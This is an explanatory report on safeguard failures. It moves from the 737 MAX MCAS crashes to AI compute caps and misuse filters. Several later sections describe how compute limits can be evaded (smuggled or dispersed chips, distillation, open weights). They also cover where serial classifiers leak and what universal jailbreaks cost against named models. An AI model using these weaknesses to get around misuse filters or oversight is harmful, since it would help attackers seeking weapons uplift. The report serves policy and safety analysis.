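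Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the revised function in a simulator and that the hazard rating had not changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no written analysis of the software after Revision C, which contained only the high-speed settings, although the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the safety assessment.

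A separate analysis of combined failures had also missed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a wrong reading. That case was already catastrophic before Boeing added MCAS, so the company did not update the analysis and never worked out what a single wrong reading would do once MCAS could act on it. The certification process concentrated on parts that had changed, and the sensors were the same as on the previous model, so it did not prompt anyone to look again. Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. AECL had similarly trusted software because earlier machines had used it safely.

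The FAA could have questioned the assessment. It initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's certification organisation, which had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing that organisation had 24 engineers. Its staff had learned about MCAS only in fragments, across several documents and briefings. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

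### Lion Air Flight 610

The sensor fault first appeared on an Indonesian Lion Air aircraft. On the flight before the accident, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. After several corrections, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cut-off switches to stop the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft with the manual wheel for the rest of the flight.

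After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to an engineer. But the written defect entry was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The faulty sensor was a recent replacement.

The next crew took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with the same fault. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. They extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

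On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and instructions to use the cut-off switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Pilots now had better instructions, but MCAS still relied on one sensor, so the aircraft's safety still depended on the pilots' response.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and other warnings started. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS push and fully countered the second, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew then discussed the cut-off switches and used them, as the procedure required.

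With the motor disconnected, MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, but the nose was still trimmed down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase, and the engines had stayed at their take-off setting, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

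The procedure worked safely only if the crew first used the electric trim to undo what MCAS had done. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA make this clearer in the flight manual. It also found that the 737 MAX training syllabus did not teach pilots how much speed affects the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator could not have shown pilots this effect because its wheel did not reproduce those forces.

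The NTSB examined the two flights that crashed and an earlier Lion Air flight that did not, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate the pilots' failure probability, but enough to reject a figure of one in 10,000. If that figure were right and the flights were independent, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would be about three in 100 million.

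### Disagreement over design, maintenance and crew action

The Indonesian investigators listed Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, and maintenance failures among the contributing factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that they also cited a lack of proper pilot training. Their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, nevertheless put most of the responsibility on the design and its approval, saying "Everything points back to the manufacturer," as quoted in The Phnom Penh Post.

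Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 gave repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a wrong sensor reading as the single probable cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a part but wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included as a cause. The Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's comments, so the agency published them itself (NTSB, 2022). France's investigators, the BEA, also published their own comments. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

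This disagreement matters less for the risk assessment than it seems, because if the crews made serious mistakes, the safeguard Boeing relied on failed, and the assessment should have allowed for that. Boeing had expected 737 MAX pilots to be experienced on the previous model, but the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX. Some countries also let airline co-pilots fly with far less than the 1,500 hours of experience the FAA requires. An assessor who counts pilots as a safeguard has to estimate how often they would fail, across the full range of pilots who will fly the aircraft.

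### The redesign

After the second crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a fault could produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further, calling on the FAA to examine whether each "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action could be catastrophic. It also called for tests in which pilots do not respond as the designer expects.

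In October 2019, Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a wrong reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counteract with the control column. Comparing the sensors lowers the demand rate, because one faulty sensor can no longer trigger MCAS. Something that misled both sensors in the same way still could, but MCAS would then push the nose down only once, and the crew could counteract it with the column even if they did not recognise the fault or use the cut-off switches.

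## Limits on computing power as the main safeguard

The safeguards on Tank 912, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX all acted on machines already in use. A limit on computing power acts earlier and is meant to stop developers from building a dangerous AI system at all. It restricts training, in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 million billion billion.

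A limit on computing power restricts one input to building a model, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, the limit will protect against less and less of the danger, even if everyone obeys it.

### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a government can restrict who gets them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Compute is also easy to measure. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips, including design, fabrication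 and the lithography that prints the circuits.

These properties help keep the failure probability, p, low because they give inspectors something to find and count. They do not affect coverage, c, which depends on whether every dangerous system needs that much compute.

### Triggers, export controls and caps

Some laws now in force use training compute to decide which AI models or developers face safety requirements. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model's safety and have testers try to make it misbehave. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US federal executive order, in force only from October 2023 to January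 2025, also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which suggests that its drafters did not think one threshold could fit every kind of danger.

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. They can slow a country's AI development, but they do not limit how much compute a permitted buyer uses for one model or apply to chips the country already has.

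A cap prohibits training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify a cap. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, so there is little agreement about where the danger begins.

The three uses depend on coverage to different degrees. The developer's own tests and filters may still catch the problem if a trigger misses a dangerous model, but there may be no other safeguard if a cap misses one, because the cap was meant to ensure that no such model existed.

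### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty with the strictest of these caps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce it:

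- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing model.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

The limit on cluster size makes the cap harder to exceed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

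Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a dangerous model. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. Some existing models already exceed the cap, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today and training becomes more efficient by a factor g each year. After t years, the same capability takes C / g^t FLOP, so the compute needed falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. This time depends only on g, which researchers have measured in several ways.

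The best-known estimate of progress from better training methods is 3× a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6× a year. It combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of capability and uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same. It attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used, with Llama 2 giving about 4× a year and Llama 3.1 giving 20×.

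MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level is falling. For each of a series of levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low compute between 2023 and 2025. The median of those lines gives a 16× reduction per year, and a weighted average gives about 60×.

| Efficiency gain a year | Source | Stated uncertainty | Compute needed falls tenfold in | Compute needed falls a hundredfold in |
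|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1× to 50× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | as above | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The interval for the 3× estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research that recalculated the interval with newer data. The reviewer, who co-wrote some of the papers, puts the current rate at about 10× a year but would not be surprised by anything from 2× to 50×. The compute needed falls tenfold in 3.3 years at 2× and in seven months at 50×.

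Consider a dangerous capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, and a cap of 10^24. The cap starts with a hundredfold margin, and the last column of the table shows how long that margin lasts. Suppose, arbitrarily, that an assessor considers each of the four rates equally likely. After two years, the capability would need less computing power than the cap allows at two of the four rates, so the expected coverage is 0.5. If inspectors miss one illegal training run in a hundred (p = 0.01), the share of the inherent risk that remains is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505. If they missed only one in a thousand, the share would still be 0.5005.

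The inspectors would also have no reason to notice anything wrong. A cap on computing power can lose half its expected coverage while every developer obeys it and every inspection finds the chips where they should be. At Buncefield, by contrast, the stuck gauge at least showed a flat line on a screen while the tank was filling.

A fixed cap on training compute becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI proposed the same figure two years later. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a developer in 2025 could do with 10^24 FLOP what would have taken 9 × 10^24 in 2023. At 6× a year, the equivalent is 3.6 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4 took.

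Hardware is improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3× a year. A cap still allows the same number of operations, but more people can afford them. Combined with a 3× yearly gain in efficiency, the hardware improvement cuts the price of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, or tenfold in about 1.7 years.

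### Which growth rate applies

MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier than going first because everyone knows the goal is possible, some of the methods may have leaked, and the leading model can generate training data for smaller ones. Catch-up progress is the right measure for a government that wants to keep today's most capable models from spreading. The measured rate may overestimate progress toward a capability that a government wants to prevent and nobody has yet reached, because there is no larger model to learn from.

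The size of MIRI's estimate is also disputed. In the discussion below the longer version of the post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one critic argued that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely, with about 2× a year for one capability level and about 30,000× for another. The critic also thought that developers had increasingly tuned their models to do well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it was. Yet the two sides made similar predictions. The critic expected the least compute needed for one score to fall from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 within a year, roughly a thirteenfold drop. Although the critic considered MIRI's estimate too high, this forecast still implies that a cap would lose a tenfold margin in under a year.

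A newer model can be more capable than its predecessor despite taking less compute to train. GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. A legal threshold set between the amounts of compute used to train them would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI did not expect this to happen again with GPT-6, so the case is better evidence that training compute can be a misleading measure of capability than that leading developers will need less of it.

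### Whether a cap would slow efficiency gains

The erosion calculation assumes that g stays the same after a cap takes effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model, separately and in combination. The improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient in total, and less than a hundred times when combined with others from the literature.

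The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network, at different scales. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. When the researchers extrapolated this growing advantage to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Most of that came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

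On this account, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few ideas that yield larger benefits as developers spend more on compute. A limit on compute would then slow efficiency gains too, so the cap would lose effectiveness more slowly than the table suggests. The limit might also make new ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise finds that the benefits of some improvements only appear at large scale.

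The experiments were small, however. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were preparing for large runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

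The level of the cap also matters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a typical large training run in 2023 used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 is about 77 times higher. Developers under that cap would keep all the benefits of scale that the study describes and lose only the further benefits of runs above the cap.

### Distillation and released weights

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. At that ratio, a developer could use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to copy most of what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. DistilBERT is old and small, so the ratio may be different for current systems.

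Part of the saving comes from how training compute is counted, since the total normally includes the small model's training but not the larger model's. A rule could count both, but that would not help if the larger model came from another company or was already public.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters set in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A cap on training does not restrict the use of these models, and capabilities at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the models above MIRI's cap, both have public weights. Users can also adapt such a model with further training, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1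 that would be at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the draft agreement's limit for existing models but high enough to need monitoring.

The timing of a cap matters as much as its level. Scher and colleagues argue that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require more invasive measures.

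### More computation at use

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. By the efficiency estimates above, this single change was equivalent to between seven months and two years of progress. Reasoning models cost substantially more to run, so some of the expense saved in training is shifted to running them.

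In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord considers inference scaling a serious threat to compute thresholds, but he notes that performance levels off at some point unless researchers find new ways to use the extra computation. Somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much computation might be unable to use most of it.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the main rules that use compute thresholds and found that none places any obligation on the computation used to run a model after training. If regulators tried to count this computation, the total would depend on what each user does with the model, which a developer cannot know when training ends. Ansari also reviewed 20 possible ways of monitoring or restricting models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that operates the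 model itself.

### Smuggled, rented and dispersed chips

Better algorithms, distillation and extra computation when a model is used can all improve capabilities without exceeding the cap. A developer may also break the cap in secret, using chips that the authorities do not know about or cannot trace to a single project. In the formula, secret violations mostly raise p, and better enforcement can lower it again.

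The number of hidden chips needed to break a cap on computing power depends on how strict the cap is. At half their rated speed, about 230 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 230,000, enough to fill a very large and conspicuous data centre. A strict cap leaves a wider safety margin against better algorithms, but fewer smuggled chips can break it.

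Accounting for a high percentage of chips can therefore give false comfort. If inspectors accounted for 99.9 per cent of a million chips (an invented figure), the missing thousand could still complete an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a month. This is why Scher and colleagues want to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if newly made chips soon outnumber them. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

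Renting computing power avoids the need to buy or smuggle chips. One proposed remedy, which Ansari describes, is to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. This suits training fairly well, because a large run usually involves an identifiable customer who commits to a lot of computing for a long time. But the check has no effect if the chips belong to a company in a country that does not require it.

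Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by spreading the training across sites too small to require registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million at the lowest threshold and $3.8 billion at the highest. These figures are projected from published experiments, mostly at smaller scales, and a real attempt might go better or worse. Because the cost rises so steeply, dispersed training threatens a low cap much more than a high one. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. MIRI's draft agreement already defines a regulated cluster by either measure.

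### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted". More compute does not always mean more risk, and much of a model's capability can come from how people use it.

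Defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge their limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call thresholds a key regulatory tool but say they are not sufficient on their own and should be used alongside others, such as tests of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler also see promise in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for gains in efficiency. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as simple but imprecise and defends them as a way to select models for closer examination.

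Later evidence on efficiency supports Hooker's objection to fixed numbers, but a fixed threshold would also cover too many models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators would have to examine more and more models above the threshold while increasingly capable ones appeared below it. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload but miss more of the small models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

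The defenders' answer still works well when the threshold is only a trigger for further scrutiny. Scrutinising a harmless model costs only time and money, and regulators can add capability tests to find dangerous models that the threshold misses. Ansari (2026) takes much the same view, keeping the thresholds as a first screen and adding controls on models in use. But this defence depends on other safeguards to make up for the threshold's mistakes, so it does not apply to a cap that is supposed to prevent dangerous models by itself.

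### How much time a cap could buy

Supporters of a cap can accept that it will erode and still want it for the delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a rough estimate of that delay. On its scale, the best models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year. Ten years under a cap set at the level of today's largest training runs would therefore produce roughly as much progress as five and a half years without one. This figure is very uncertain, because the estimate for fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Those ten years could produce anywhere from about two to nine years of ordinary progress. If efficiency gains are slower, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, the delay would be longer.

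Scher and colleagues do not think a cap would be enough. Their draft also prohibits research that would make general AI models more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If such a ban slowed efficiency growth from 6× a year to 1.5× (an invented figure), a hundredfold margin would last more than 11 years instead of 2.6. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make a ban easier to monitor.

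A ban would have to stop sudden breakthroughs as well as gradual progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance that large would immediately use up over 40 per cent of a hundredfold margin (measured in orders of magnitude), possibly without warning. A different approach to AI that needed little compute could get around the cap.

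The research ban and the cap protect against different things, so together they provide some defence in depth. But both rely on the same coalition and largely on the same governments' willingness to enforce the rules. If the United States or China withdrew, the cap, the tracking of chips and the research ban could all fail together. The draft also lets countries keep their existing chips so that people can go on benefiting from current AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke away could therefore move quickly, leaving the others little time to respond. They chose this version even though dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more.

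## Misuse filters as the main safeguard

A misuse filter is for a model that the public can already use, whereas a cap on computing power is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. The filter should block requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon while letting everyone else use the model for ordinary work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a case in which much depends on such filters. The two products run on the same weights. Fable 5 is available to anyone and has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters, and Anthropic gives it only to a small number of vetted partners. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on chemical or biological weapons. An article from the Combating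 Terrorism Center defines uplift as how far a model's answer helps someone towards an outcome they could not have reached without it, or not as quickly or reliably. Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

In one of the June tests, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn these into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials, and an older model, Opus 4.8, in 8.8 per cent. When Fable 5's filter detects a cybersecurity request, most versions of the product pass it to Opus 4.8. A user who gets past the filter therefore has a model that succeeds roughly ten times as often as the one that handles detected requests.

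Anthropic judged the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be low but not negligible. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its previous models. It also thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. A filter doesn't protect against stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without it.

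### Which safeguards fail together

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has two drawbacks, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Much of that knowledge has legitimate uses, and a modest amount of further training may restore what a developer has removed. The Forum's members therefore rely more on safeguards that act once the model is in use, and they usually combine several.

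Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate detectors that check what the user sends and what the model produces. If an account keeps triggering them, the company can ban it, and identity checks make it harder for the banned user to open another. Vetted access restricts the most dangerous capabilities to customers the company has investigated.

Several of these safeguards share a weakness, so together they provide less defence in depth than they appear to. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on detecting from the conversation that a request is harmful, so a request that hides its purpose well enough to get past one may well get past the other. Bans depend on the classifiers too, since the company has no reason to close the account of a user who never triggers them. Vetted access is more independent because it depends on who the customer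 is, but it can fail in other ways, for instance if somebody steals a vetted customer's password. If somebody stole the model's weights, all of these safeguards would fail.

Two detectors can also be arranged so that the second adds no protection against misses by the first. In Anthropic's cyber filter, a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. This avoids running the second model on every message and can reduce false alarms, but an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the probe misses 2 per cent of attacks and the second model misses 3 per cent of the attacks it receives (invented figures). The filter then misses 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9 per cent. If each stage could block an attack by itself, and their misses were independent, together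 they would miss only 0.06 per cent.

The failure probability, p, also depends on how hard people try to evade the filter. In one set of cyber tests where nobody was trying to, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7 per cent. It flagged them after an average of 27 steps, so the model had often done some work by then. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker, the attacker completed 5 per cent of a different set of tasks. The company does not consider this a serious weakness, because some of those tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

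### The safety case of Clymer and colleagues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. If the developer accepts that the model is capable enough, it can make a control case, which is an argument that safeguards will prevent the misuse. Anthropic could not make a convincing inability case for known weapons, so it had to rely on a control case.

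The most detailed public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It describes an imaginary developer that wants to show its model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and only attempts that take more than two weeks count.

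The developer first asks experts how many attempts to expect per year, how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how much harm a success would do. For any given level of help from AI, the expected harm is then:

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm per success. The chance of success after time t is p(t), and f(t) is the distribution of time attackers will spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

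The experts estimate p(t) for a world without the model, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p(t) for a version of the model with no safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the harm the model would add without safeguards.

To measure how much of this the safeguards prevent, the developer pays a red team to try to defeat them. The red team works through a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. The developer also grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's), because an attacker gains nothing from a wrong answer. It doesn't ban anyone during the test, since constant bans would leave the team little time to look for other weaknesses. Instead, it tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their recorded times. A second team measures how much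 time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

The developer then allows for the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

If r is the number of harmful requests answered and Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, the work would take r/Q days on the unprotected model. E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. If 30 days of work requires another 60 days of evasion, the attacker's chance of success after 90 days with safeguards (p_post) equals their chance after 30 days without them (p_pre). Many attackers will have given up before day 90.

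Finally, the developer recalculates the annual risk with p_post, subtracts the risk in a world without the model, and compares the difference with its threshold.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a type of cyberattack that does £10 million of damage when it succeeds. Ninety give up after three months and ten keep trying for a year. The developer will release the model if it adds no more than £1 million of expected damage per year.

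The red team finds that each month of useful work takes three further months of evading the filters. An attacker who persists for a year therefore gets three months of useful work done, and is as likely to succeed as someone who used the unprotected model for three months. An attacker who gives up after three months gets about three weeks of work done, which is too little to succeed.

| | Chance of success after 3 months | Chance of success after 12 months | Successes a year | Expected damage a year |
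|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | £0.2 million |
| Model without safeguards | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.9 | £19 million |
| Model with safeguards | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | £1 million |

Without safeguards, the model adds £18.8 million of expected damage per year. With them it adds £0.8 million, which is under the threshold.

The result is very sensitive to the red team's estimate. Suppose that real attackers need only one month of evasion for each month of useful work. The persistent attackers then get six months of useful work, and the others get six weeks. If their chances of success are then 0.03 and 0.002, there are 0.48 successes per year and the model adds £4.6 million in damage. Half of the safeguards' value came from making the 90 less patient attackers give up. Those attackers now have some chance of success, which is partly why a threefold overestimate of the evasion time raises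 the added damage almost sixfold.

The worst failure is a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that gets past the safeguards for nearly any request. If somebody publishes one, evasion takes almost no time, and the added damage rises towards £18.8 million. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps red-teaming after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the model. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their work. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary and their simulation's parameters as highly uncertain. They also leave open the problem that a month would be far too slow if an attacker could do the damage within days.

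### Where the safety case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, but an AI model known to be helpful might attract people who would otherwise never have tried, which would raise the demand rate. Another is that attempts are independent, but one person who publishes a jailbreak helps all the others. The number of attackers and the damage per success also come from expert judgment, and an error in either directly affects the result. If there were 1,000 attackers in the example instead of 100, the added damage would be £8 million with the same safeguards.

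The safety case also depends on the claim that the model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route. Experts have to support this claim, because the red team's results don't cover other routes. In June 2026, Anthropic's main concern about novel weapons was well-resourced groups, which can spend far more time on evasion than a novice and may be able to steal the model instead. A safety case covering these groups would need different evidence.

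### FAR.AI's test of four models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compares safeguards at different companies. FAR.AI's researchers built an automated toolkit from known types of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

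| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, or $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are lower bounds only for attacks that use this toolkit. The test can't show whether the true cost of such an attack is $15,000 or $15 million, and a skilled attacker might know a cheaper method. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It assumed a low-effort attacker, withheld some attacks, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

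Many of the novices in the safety case could afford $14,000, since they may have up to $30,000. Only the first attacker has to pay it, so if 100 people use the same jailbreak, it costs an average of $140 each.

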